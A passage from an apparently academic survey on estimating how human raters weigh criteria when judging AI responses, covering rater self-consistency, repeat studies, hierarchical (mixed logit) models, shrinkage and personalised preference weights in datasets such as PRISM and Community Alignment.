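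Chen and colleagues computed twelve features of the responses in PRISM, and length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for information. Controlling for length doesn't settle this, because the weight on detail then measures how much raters value fitting more detail into the same number of words.

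A regression weight need not reflect a causal effect. Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with choices without necessarily influencing them, and that a reward model can learn them either way. A correlation is enough to predict choices in similar data. The claim that a rater values detail is stronger, because it implies that adding detail and changing nothing else would make the rater more likely to choose a response.

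Researchers can test such a claim by editing responses, but edits often change more than intended. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound unsure, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and they had to exclude the refusals from the main comparison. Researchers should therefore score the edited responses on the other criteria too.

### Is a weighted sum adequate?

In the logit choice model, a gain in helpfulness adds the same amount to a response's utility whether the response is safe or dangerous. Some raters may not judge this way. Suppose a rater approves of a response only if it is both helpful and safe. This rater judges 100 responses, of which 40 are both, 30 are only helpful, 10 are only safe and 20 are neither. Fitting a weighted sum to these approvals by ordinary least squares gives helpfulness a weight of 0.40 and safety a weight of 0.72, although the rater's rule treats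 them identically. If 10 responses were only helpful and 30 only safe, the weights would be swapped. Two raters with the same rule could therefore appear to have opposite priorities because they saw different responses.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that a linear fit can reverse the order of two criteria in this way. Their method assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall judgment. They find the best-fitting such function, with a penalty for departing from a weighted sum, and choose the size of the penalty using held-out data.

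They tried it on 332,349 Tripadvisor reviews, in which travellers rated hotels overall and on six criteria. The flexible function reduced the squared prediction error only from 0.245 to 0.217, since most of the error was noise, but it removed 69% of the error that a better function could have removed. With the other criteria at three stars, improving service from one star to two raised the overall rating considerably, while improving it from four to five made almost no difference. A weighted sum predicts these ratings fairly well but misses this pattern.

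Overall ratings in reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference, also depart from a weighted sum, because each criterion affects the rating more when the other criteria score higher. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews from 2026 that scored papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. One more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 points when the other criteria scored 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 points when they scored 3 or 4. The weighted sum had the largest held-out error of the models they tried.

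This pattern may arise because reviewers value a contribution more when the paper is sound. It may also arise because they add up the criteria and then stretch the upper part of the rating scale, which would leave the trade-offs between criteria unchanged. A single set of weights would misrepresent their priorities only in the first case.

Flexible functions need a lot of data. Ignoring terms that change more slowly, halving Kitch and Shah's guaranteed bound on the error takes 2^d times as many judgments, where d is the number of criteria. With six criteria, that is 64 times as many, far more than one rater can supply. The assumption that more of a criterion is never worse also fails for raters who prefer a medium length.

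As a practical compromise, Fradkin and colleagues keep the weighted sum but estimate from the data how much each step on the accuracy scale is worth. For an average user, falling from 10 to 7 lowers utility by 0.29 units, while falling from 7 to 3 lowers it by about 1.0. All users share this curve, so its shape can be estimated from the pooled data. Only one number for accuracy varies from person to person, a weight that stretches or flattens the curve.

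## Checking whether raters agree with themselves

After scoring every response on the criteria, but before estimating weights, researchers should find out how often raters give the same answer when they see the same item again. If a rater prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Thursday, fixed weights predict the same choice on both days, so one of the predictions must be wrong.

Suppose a rater picks A with probability p each time, and the second answer doesn't depend on the first. The two answers then match with probability p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.8 this is 68%, while a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. But if the rater is certain about 36% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest, the answers also match 68% of the time, and no model can be right more often than that. In general, an agreement rate g limits the accuracy of any model as follows:

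$$g \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2g-1}}{2}$$

Repeats also provide a baseline for disagreement between raters. If raters a and b pick A with probabilities p_a and p_b, their rate of disagreement with each other exceeds their average rate of disagreement with themselves by exactly

$$(p_a - p_b)^2$$

The two raters in the helpfulness and safety example picked A 73% and 27% of the time. They would disagree with each other 61% of the time, but each would disagree with themselves 39% of the time. Without repeats, all of the 61% might look like a difference in weights.

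### Designing a repeat study

In a repeat study, each rater judges some items twice without seeing the earlier answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of a rater's items in routine work and 20–30% when validating an important dataset. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater to estimate that rater's consistency reliably. At the routine rate, a rater needs hundreds of judgments to reach that minimum, since 20 repeats are 5% of 400. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 choices, so repeating 8% of them would give about five repeats.

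If a rater agrees with themselves 75% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Five repeats from each of 300 raters estimate the pool's average consistency to within a point or two. A small share of repeats can therefore show whether a dataset is usable, but it is a poor basis for excluding individual raters.

The delay before repeating an item has to be long enough for raters to forget their first answer, but a long delay gives their views time to change. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items in between, preferably repeating the item in a separate session, and waiting one to two weeks for a thorough study. Researchers can also repeat some items within a session and others across sessions. If agreement is high within sessions and lower across them, something has changed between sessions, such as the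 rater's mood or opinion.

To test whether raters agree with themselves, a study must get both answers from the same person. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed the two orders of a pair to different people so that memory couldn't influence the result. Its inconsistency rate therefore mixes reversals by one person with differences between people.

Swapping the responses in a random half of the repeats makes it possible to measure how much a rater favours one side. A rater whose weighted sum favours A by 0.5, and who adds 1 to whichever response is on the left, picks A with probability 0.82 when it is on the left and 0.38 when it is on the right. The rater's two answers match 70% of the time if A is on the left both times and 42% of the time if the order is swapped. Researchers who swapped every repeat would see only the 42% and might conclude that the rater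 was guessing.

Researchers should also draw the repeated items at random from the ordinary ones, because a person's consistency depends heavily on how hard the choices are. A "no preference" option helps too, because without it a rater who finds two responses equal has to pick one and may pick differently the next time.

### How often people reverse themselves

There is little direct evidence on how consistently raters judge AI responses. In a small study from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the participant, and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer much better,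 and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

Strong preferences should be more stable, but the sample is too small to establish the size of the difference. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 15-point gap would have a standard error of about 11 points. The rates may also slightly understate stability, since a participant who switched from a slight preference to a tie counted as disagreeing.

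Because slight preferences were unstable, the researchers kept only strong ones for their reward model, which predicted 72.8% of them correctly. They note that this approaches the retest rate of 73.9%, but that rate is the lowest possible value of the ceiling. By the formula above, the ceiling could be as high as about 85%. Their model gives all participants the same weights, so individual weights might still improve on it considerably.

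Larger studies have looked at a different kind of choice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed on a few attributes, such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list, and the researchers fitted a logit choice model to each person's answers. In their second study, 52 people answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the patient pairs appeared twice in every session.

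On three pairs where almost everyone agreed, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three contested pairs, they did so 86–88% of the time, so any two of a person's answers to the same pair matched roughly 80% of the time. The same people can look almost perfectly consistent or fairly unreliable, depending on which pairs the researchers repeat. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the inconsistency, since participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

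Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They shuffled the attributes and the side each patient appeared on. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when each patient was better on several attributes. Comparing AI responses usually involves such trade-offs too, and raters have to find them in the text rather than read them from a list.

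Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 83% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 78%. This gap understates how much more people differ from each other than from themselves. The models of the same person used one session each, so they contained more estimation error than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. When the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs.

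### Absent and constructed preferences

People may reverse themselves because they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer from such a person a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. Converse found in 1964 that people asked about some political issues months apart gave almost random answers.

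Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for similar prompts that the same rater had scored. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were. They report higher inconsistency rates for the median rater, 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

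The two PRISM figures seem to describe different sets of pairs. An appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent, close to the median rater's 56.4%. The reported average score difference of 23.7 points across all candidate pairs also suggests this. If only 19.9% of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by at least 59 points on average, which is implausibly large.

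Neither figure measures how often PRISM's raters contradict themselves. Because the similarity threshold applied to prompts, and up to four models answered each opening prompt, the larger set probably consists mostly of pairs of different answers to the same prompt. A rater who scores one answer 80 and another 50 is expressing a preference. The smaller set has the same problem, since 135 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but the responses differed in 70 of those 135.

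The PluriHarms figure also needs correcting. It is based on seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater had scored that prompt more than 15 points higher, as a careful rater should.

The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they test the effect of wording. In these pairs, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Raters on average scored the first version of that request 15 points higher, so they may have seen a real difference.

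The clearest reversals are 44 pairs in PRISM whose scores differed by 35 points on average even though the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified these cases by the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether several standards of judgment conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference.

| Classification | Cases | Average difference | Example and scores |
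|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

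These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among raters, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed and don't report how many identical pairs received similar scores. The classification also depends on judgment. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, counted as non-attitudes, largely because the researchers couldn't think of a preference someone might have about a greeting. But PRISM's raters often scored several answers together, so a greeting could have gained or lost points by comparison with the other answers on the screen.

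None of the 18 cases involving opinions, contested values or specific tasks counted as a non-attitude. This gives little support to the worry that raters have no preferences on the value-laden questions that matter most for alignment. It fits better with the explanation that raters have relevant considerations in mind but weigh them differently on different occasions.

### Does filtering out inconsistent raters help?

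Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases harm judgments. For each PluriHarms rater, they calculated how much the scores varied among prompts about the same kind of harm, and divided this by the variation among random sets of that rater's scores. This inconsistency ratio correlated at −0.65 with the rater's average harm score. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average.

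Because the ratio doesn't use repeated items, though, it may measure something other than inconsistency. Prompts on a single theme can range from harmless to plainly dangerous. A rater who scores only by severity may vary as much within a theme as across themes, giving a ratio near 1, which the researchers read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. A rater who gives high scores to anything that mentions self-harm would have a lower ratio and probably a higher average. Each rater could still give exactly the same scores when shown the same prompts again. The correlation may therefore reflect a difference in weights, with one rater attending to severity and the other to the topic.

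The same ratio underlies the finding that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The simulation drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 of PluriHarms' 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages, so the effect of removing inconsistent raters would be 11.3%.

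Filtering out less consistent raters changes the labels but doesn't necessarily improve them. The less consistent half was also more permissive, so removing it makes the remaining pool stricter and could exclude a legitimate view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, so developers couldn't use those traits to screen raters in advance.

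### Weak preferences and consistent misreadings

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who sometimes reverses may still have a weak preference. For example, someone who picks A 75% of the time will give matching answers to only 62.5% of repeats.

The pattern of reversals can help distinguish a weak preference from no preference. If a rater has weak but real preferences, reversals should be common when the weighted sums of two responses nearly tie and rare when one response is far ahead. Boerstler and colleagues found this pattern on their contested kidney pairs, where a person's stability had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the gap between the patients' weighted sums. However, they had used the repeated pairs to estimate the weights, which could produce part of the correlation. Keswani and colleagues left the repeated pairs out of the estimation and still found more reversals on close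 calls.

Some people in the study also changed their answers while their weights stayed fairly steady. Of the 404 participants, 55 had less stable answers than the median participant but more stable models from session to session. Another 153 were below the median on both measures. Models trained on each person's own answers had error rates 16 percentage points higher for these 153 than for the 147 who were stable on both. Fixed weights describe the 55 reasonably well, but for many of the 153 they may average over changing priorities or noise.

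Choices alone often can't show why priorities change. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied more and more on a single attribute in later sessions. They may have tired and simplified the task, or worked out what mattered to them. Asking for reasons at the second judgment could help distinguish these cases, and Boerstler and colleagues suggest collecting explanations for this purpose.

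A rater who misreads a criterion the same way every time can still agree closely with themselves, so repeat ratings can't reveal the misreading. To find such misreadings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria, and testing whether particular items work differently in different groups.

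## Estimating weights for each rater with a hierarchical model

If repeated items show that raters mostly answer consistently, researchers can then estimate each rater's weights. The simplest method is to fit a separate logistic regression to each rater's choices. This assumes nothing about how raters resemble one another, and it works well with several hundred varied comparisons per rater, but most raters supply far fewer.

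Suppose a rater gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and judges ten pairs in which one response is a unit more helpful and the two are otherwise alike. The rater has a 73% chance of picking the more helpful response in each pair. If the rater picks it in k of the ten pairs, the regression estimates the weight as ln(k/(10 − k)). Seven such choices give an estimate of 0.85, which is close to the true weight. But by chance, the rater makes nine such choices 16% of the time, which gives an estimate of 2.20, and only five such choices 7% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. The rater picks the more helpful response in all ten pairs 4% of the time. The estimate is then infinite, and software reports a large number that depends mainly on when its search stopped.

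With five criteria, infinite estimates are much more common. Even if a rater chooses by coin toss, and the responses in each pair differ on all five criteria by freely varying amounts, some set of weights will predict every choice correctly 50% of the time after ten comparisons. The chance falls to 6% after 16 comparisons and 1% after 20, but it falls more slowly for raters with real preferences, whose choices are easier to predict. Dropping the raters with infinite estimates would be a mistake because it would remove many of those with the strongest and most consistent preferences.

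Researchers who study consumer choice have the same problem. CRAN's *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, a guide for users of the statistics language R, notes that estimating each person's weights separately requires many choices per person, which researchers seldom have. In the simulations of *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, separate models for each person overfitted the data, meaning that they fitted noise as well as preferences.

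### A population of weights

The usual remedy is to let each rater have their own weights but assume that these come from a common distribution, most often a normal one:

$$w_a \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

The list μ holds the average weight on each criterion, and the matrix Σ describes how raters vary around those averages. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance τ² of the weights on each criterion, and the other entries show which weights tend to go together. If every τ is zero, all raters share the same weights, so the model is pooled. If every τ is very large, one rater's choices provide no information about another's, so the model amounts to a separate regression for each rater. The data determine where the model falls between these extremes.

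Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, and economists call it mixed logit. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) traces mixed logit to two papers from 1980. In marketing, *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* applied the approach to estimate how customers differ, using surveys that asked each customer only a few questions.

The average weight can be near zero even when individuals have strong preferences. *Individual-Level Parameters* (Train, 2012) gives the example of anglers choosing where to fish. Some like sites with a campground because they can stay overnight, while others dislike campgrounds. A hierarchical model can represent this with a small μ and a large τ.

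Even when most raters lean the same way, μ differs from the weight a pooled model would find. Suppose raters' weights on helpfulness have a mean (μ) of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Overall, a response that is one unit more helpful wins 65% of the time, which gives a pooled weight of 0.61. The pooled weight is smaller than μ because raters who disagree partly cancel each other out, which looks the same as noise in the pooled data.

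To tell the two apart, the model uses the fact that a rater keeps the same weights from one choice to the next. For the t-th pair that rater a judged, let d_at be the chosen response's advantage over the rejected one on each criterion. The probability of all n of the rater's choices is then

$$L_a(\mu, \Sigma) = \int \left[\prod_{t=1}^{n} \sigma(w \cdot d_{at})\right] \text{Normal}(w; \mu, \Sigma)\, dw$$

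The product in brackets is the probability of the rater's choices if their weights were w. The integral averages this probability over all the weights a rater might have, giving more influence to weights that are more common in the population.

Because the product is inside the integral, the likelihood depends on how consistent each rater's choices are. In the earlier example, half the raters picked A 73% of the time and half picked it 27% of the time, so the pool split evenly. If every rater had tossed a coin, a rater's choices on two such pairs would match 50% of the time. With the two kinds of rater, they match 61% of the time, and the extra agreement shows that raters differ. Estimating Σ therefore requires rater identifiers and at least two choices from many of the raters. With a single choice per rater, we could detect the spread only from subtle departures from the sigmoid curve.

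### Weights from eight moral judgments

An early application to moral judgment shows how much we can learn about one rater from the others. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. A typical session has 13 dilemmas. The paper described the outcomes by 18 features, such as how many of the people spared were old, female or doctors, and gave each visitor a weight on every feature.

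Kim and colleagues fitted the hierarchical model to eight judgments per person and tested it on the other five, using samples of 4 to 128 people. Eight judgments are far too few to determine 18 weights separately. They also fitted two pooled models and one that estimated each person's weights from that person's judgments alone, so its accuracy stayed flat as the sample grew. The hierarchical model kept improving. Kim and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy than the pooled models to giving each person their own weights, and its higher accuracy than the separate model to the distribution those weights share.

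Part of the benefit can come from the correlations in Σ. Someone who puts a high value on saving infants probably puts a high value on saving pregnant women too, so a choice about one helps predict the other. Suppose the weights on two criteria have equal spread and a correlation of 0.6. If a rater's choices raise the estimate on the first criterion by 0.30 above the average, the model raises the estimate on the second by 0.18, even if the rater never saw a pair that differed on the second. For AI responses, this could help with criteria that seldom vary, but the estimate then depends on the rater resembling other people and would be misleading for someone with an unusual combination of weights.

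Estimating correlations also takes a lot of data. With K criteria, Σ has K(K + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 15 for five criteria and 171 for the 18 features of the Moral Machine. With few raters, it is often safer to assume the weights are uncorrelated or use a prior that favours weak correlations.

### Three ways to fit the model

The integral in the likelihood has no exact formula, so researchers approximate it.

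**Simulated likelihood**, described by Revelt and Train (1999) in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, replaces the integral with an average. For given values of μ and Σ, the computer draws many sets of weights from the normal distribution, calculates the probability of a person's choices under each set, and averages those probabilities. It then searches for the μ and Σ that make everyone's choices most probable. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate each person's weights, averaging the same draws but giving more influence to those that better fit that person's choices.

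A toy example with one criterion and three draws, −1, 0 and 1, shows both steps. A rater judged five pairs that differed by one unit of helpfulness and picked the more helpful response four times. The probability of these choices is 0.004 if the weight is −1, 0.031 if it is 0 and 0.077 if it is 1. The simulated likelihood is the average of these probabilities, 0.037. Averaging the three draws in proportion to these probabilities gives an estimate of 0.65 for the rater's weight. A separate regression for this rater would give ln 4 = 1.39. Real analyses use far more draws. In Revelt and Train's tests, 1,000 evenly spread draws did as well as 10,000, while 100 were slightly worse.

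**Markov chain Monte Carlo** draws a large sample of plausible values for μ, Σ and every rater's weights together. One common version alternates between drawing new weights for each rater, given the rater's choices and the current μ and Σ, and drawing a new μ and Σ, given everyone's current weights. After many rounds, researchers discard the early values and keep the rest. Allenby and Rossi introduce the method in *Hierarchical Bayes* with a case study from conjoint analysis.

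This approach requires priors for μ and Σ. Kim and colleagues centred the prior for the average weights on zero and used the LKJ prior for Σ, with a setting that mildly favours weak correlations. The advantage is that the results include the uncertainty about μ and Σ. The simplest use of simulated likelihood treats the estimates of μ and Σ as exact, which makes individual estimates look too precise, although Revelt and Train show how to correct for this.

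**Two-stage estimation** starts with the separate regressions and then corrects for their noise. Movva and colleagues used it for Community Alignment. The estimated weights vary more than the true ones, because sampling error adds to the real differences:

$$\text{variance of estimated weights} \approx \tau^2 + \text{average } se^2$$

Here se is the standard error of a rater's estimate. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.65 and a typical standard error of 0.50, then τ² is about 0.65² − 0.50² = 0.17 and τ is about 0.42. Most of the variation between these estimates would be noise. More refined versions of the two-stage method give precise estimates more influence, but they still require a finite estimate from each rater. The method is therefore a poor choice when raters made only ten judgments each, though it is fast and easy to check when they made hundreds.

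### How shrinkage works

All three methods pull a rater's estimate towards the population average. With one criterion and normal distributions, the size of the pull has a simple formula. A rater's own estimate ŵ_a equals the true weight plus an error with variance se², and the true weights vary around μ with variance τ². Bayes' rule combines ŵ_a and μ in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance:

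$$\tilde{w}_a = \frac{\hat{w}_a/se^2 + \mu/\tau^2}{1/se^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom by τ² · se² gives

$$\tilde{w}_a = B\,\hat{w}_a + (1-B)\,\mu, \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + se^2}$$

The factor B is the share of the rater's own estimate that the model keeps. It rises from near 0 toward 1 as raters differ more from one another or as the rater supplies more data.

The standard error follows from the earlier result that each comparison adds p(1 − p)d² to the precision of a weight. If researchers standardise the criterion so that the differences between responses have a standard deviation of 1, d² averages 1. If choices are close to 50–50, p(1 − p) is about 1/4. The precision after n judgments is therefore about n/4, so se² is about 4/n. The table uses the largest and second-largest spreads that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment, whose median rater made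 67 choices.

| Judgments by the rater | Standard error | Factor B if τ = 0.42 | Factor B if τ = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 67 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

A rater's own data and the population average count equally when n = 4/τ², which is about 23 judgments for the larger spread and 83 for the smaller one.

Suppose the average weight on some criterion is −0.37, with τ = 0.42, and a rater's own estimate is +0.50. If the estimate comes from 16 judgments, the model shrinks it to −0.01, so the rater looks indifferent to the criterion. If it comes from 100 judgments, the model shrinks it only to +0.34. A rater who seems unusual after 16 judgments is quite likely to be an ordinary one whose choices were unrepresentative by chance. The hierarchical model allows for this, but it also makes raters who really are unusual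 look more ordinary than they are.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that choices are close to 50–50, that the criteria are uncorrelated and that μ and τ are known. If a rater picks the likelier response 80% of the time, se² rises to about 6/n and the factor of 0.41 falls to 0.31. A correlation of 0.7 with another criterion would alone lower the factor from 0.41 to 0.26. In Community Alignment, only about four of the 32 features are active in a typical pair, so a rater who makes 16 choices sees responses that differ on a given feature only about twice, and whether those two pairs are informative is largely luck.

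The amount of data needed to estimate a rater's weights depends on how much people differ. Revelt and Train simulated 300 customers whose weights on two attributes had a standard deviation of 1, more than twice the largest spread in Community Alignment. Guessing the population average for everyone gave a typical error of 0.80. Observing one choice among three products per customer reduced this to about 0.72, ten choices to 0.45, twenty to 0.35, and fifty to 0.25. They used the true μ and Σ, so errors in practice would be somewhat larger.

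### Who prefers prose in Community Alignment?

Movva and colleagues applied the two-stage method to the features that their neural network had discovered. They took one feature at a time and gave each rater a personal weight on it:

$$P_a(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a}\, z_j + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \text{Normal}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

As before, z_j is the difference between the responses on feature j, ℓ is the difference in length, and the weights adjust only for length. The weights reflect a rater's consistency as well as priorities, so τ_j can overstate how much raters' priorities differ.

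The table lists the five features with the largest spread and, for contrast, one of the two with the smallest. The last column, calculated from the normal distribution, shows what share of raters would lean the opposite way from the average.

| What response A has more of | Average weight | Spread (τ) | Raters leaning the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
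| Drafts written as plain prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete suggestions, without ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Raters clearly differ most over prose and lists. For an average rater, one standard deviation more prose multiplies the odds of choosing a response by 0.69. The factor is 0.45 for a rater one standard deviation below the average and 1.05, close to indifference, for a rater one standard deviation above it. The next four features have almost equal spreads in their weights across raters, so their order could easily change with a different sample. When the researchers split the raters into two halves and ranked 31 features by spread in each, the two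 rankings correlated at 0.77. This check used only raters with at least 200 judgments, about three times the median, and they may not be typical.

The last row shows why counting raters on each side can mislead. Raters are more evenly divided over outdoor activities than over prose, but nearly all of them give outdoor activities so little weight that the disagreement hardly matters.

Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer prose to lists. A normal distribution with the published mean and spread gives 19%, and rounding can account for the difference. The 18% describes the fitted distribution, and counting individual estimates would give a different answer. After 16 judgments per rater, about 29% of the separate estimates would be positive, indicating a preference for prose, because noise makes the estimates positive for many raters who prefer lists. Only about 9% of the shrunken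 estimates would be positive, because shrinkage makes the estimates negative for many raters who prefer prose. Researchers should therefore use the fitted distribution to find out how common a preference is, and the shrunken estimate to predict what a particular rater will choose.

### Do personal weights improve predictions?

A difference between raters is more convincing if it helps predict choices that the model hasn't seen. Movva and colleagues first fitted a pooled model to raters who had made relatively few judgments. For each of the more prolific raters, they then estimated a personal adjustment δ to selected weights, using between 1 and 16 of the rater's conversations, and tested the result on the rest. The adjustments had a normal prior centred on zero. In practice this means adding a penalty of

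$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\tau^2}$$

to the quantity that the regression minimises, so that a large adjustment needs strong evidence. The penalty also keeps the estimates finite when a feature predicts all of a rater's choices.

They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), which shows how well a model separates two outcomes. The AUC is the probability that the model rates response A as more likely to be chosen in a random pair where raters chose A than in a random pair where they chose B. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

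With 16 conversations per rater, adjusting only the weight on prose raised the AUC by up to 1.1%, a statistically significant but small gain. A pooled model with all the features had an AUC of 0.687 on this dataset, so a gain of this size would bring it to about 0.70.

Better estimates of this one weight couldn't add much more. If the log-odds are roughly normal, a spread of 0.42 means that even perfect knowledge of every rater's weight on prose would raise the AUC only to about 0.71. The minority who prefer prose gain the most from a personal weight, and raters near the average gain nothing. Personal weights on more criteria could together bring a larger improvement, but the other spreads are about half as large, so each weight would add less and take more data to estimate.

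Movva and colleagues chose to personalise formatting partly because doing so seems harmless. They were more cautious about political or value-laden features, since adapting to those could trap users in an echo chamber. Choosing which features to personalise is easier with a separate weight for each feature than with a model that personalises everything at once.

### When raters form camps

The estimate that 18% of raters prefer prose depends on the assumption that weights follow a normal distribution. Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, point out that this distribution is symmetric, has a single peak and always includes both positive and negative values. It therefore poorly describes weights that all have the same sign, or raters who fall into distinct groups.

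Very different populations of raters can have the same mean and spread. Each row of the next table describes a pool whose weights on prose have a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42.

| Population | Raters who prefer prose |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 19% |
| 10% of raters at +0.89, 90% at −0.51 | 10% |
| 50% at +0.05, 50% at −0.79 | 50% |
| 60% at −0.03, 40% at −0.88 | 0% |

Assuming the wrong shape also distorts individual estimates. For example, a rater in the second population might strongly favor prose, with a true weight of +0.89, and have an individual estimate after 16 judgments that is exactly right. A model with a normal distribution shrinks that estimate to +0.15, which is nearly neutral, because under that distribution only about one rater in 750 would have a weight that high. A model that included the two camps would estimate +0.68, because the rater probably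 belongs to the smaller one. After 100 judgments the normal model gives +0.66, so the assumption matters much less.

This may explain why simulation results have been more favorable to the normal distribution. *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* found that a hierarchical model and a model that sorts people into groups recovered individual weights equally well. The hierarchical model did well even when the true weights came from a mixture of distributions. However, the people in these simulations rated products instead of choosing between them. A rating usually carries more information than a choice, and the assumed population distribution matters less when there is more information about each person.

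McFadden and Train proved that mixed logit can approximate arbitrarily closely any model in which people maximise a randomly varying utility. But the approximation requires a suitable distribution of weights and suitable criteria, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find them, so it doesn't justify choosing a normal distribution in particular.

Researchers can compare several distributions and see which predicts new choices best. A lognormal distribution, which allows only positive values, might suit the weight on factual accuracy, since few people prefer errors. Its long tail can produce implausibly large weights, though. A mixture of several normal distributions can have several peaks. Researchers can also replace the continuous distribution with a few discrete classes of raters.

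Revelt and Train also suggest a check on a fitted model. The model gives each rater a distribution of plausible weights based on their choices, and the average of these distributions over all raters should match the fitted population distribution. If the fitted distribution is normal but the average has two peaks, raters may fall into two groups. A mismatch can also result from too few simulation draws, too small a sample or a search that stopped at the wrong solution. The check is unlikely to detect a wrong population distribution when raters made few judgments, because shrinkage then makes each rater's distribution resemble the assumed one.

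### Methods that adjust a single reward

Two recent methods bring parts of this approach into the training of language models. Both let raters differ, but neither estimates separate criterion weights.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, extend direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's reward depends on how much likelier the trained model is to write it than the original model was. The probability that a rater prefers A is σ(β · Δr), where Δr is the gap between the two rewards and β is a fixed number, often 0.1. MixDPO instead draws β from a distribution of positive values, which it learns during training:

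$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \int_0^\infty \sigma(\beta\, \Delta r)\, p(\beta)\, d\beta$$

This is mixed logit with a single random weight, on overall quality. If Δr is positive, every β makes A more likely to be chosen, so raters can differ in how strongly they favour A but not in which response they favour. For the two raters who pick A 73% and 27% of the time, MixDPO can only set Δr to zero, as a pooled model would. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of quality, not which qualities matter to them. The method also averages over β separately for each comparison and doesn't use rater identifiers, so it can't learn from a rater's consistency across comparisons.

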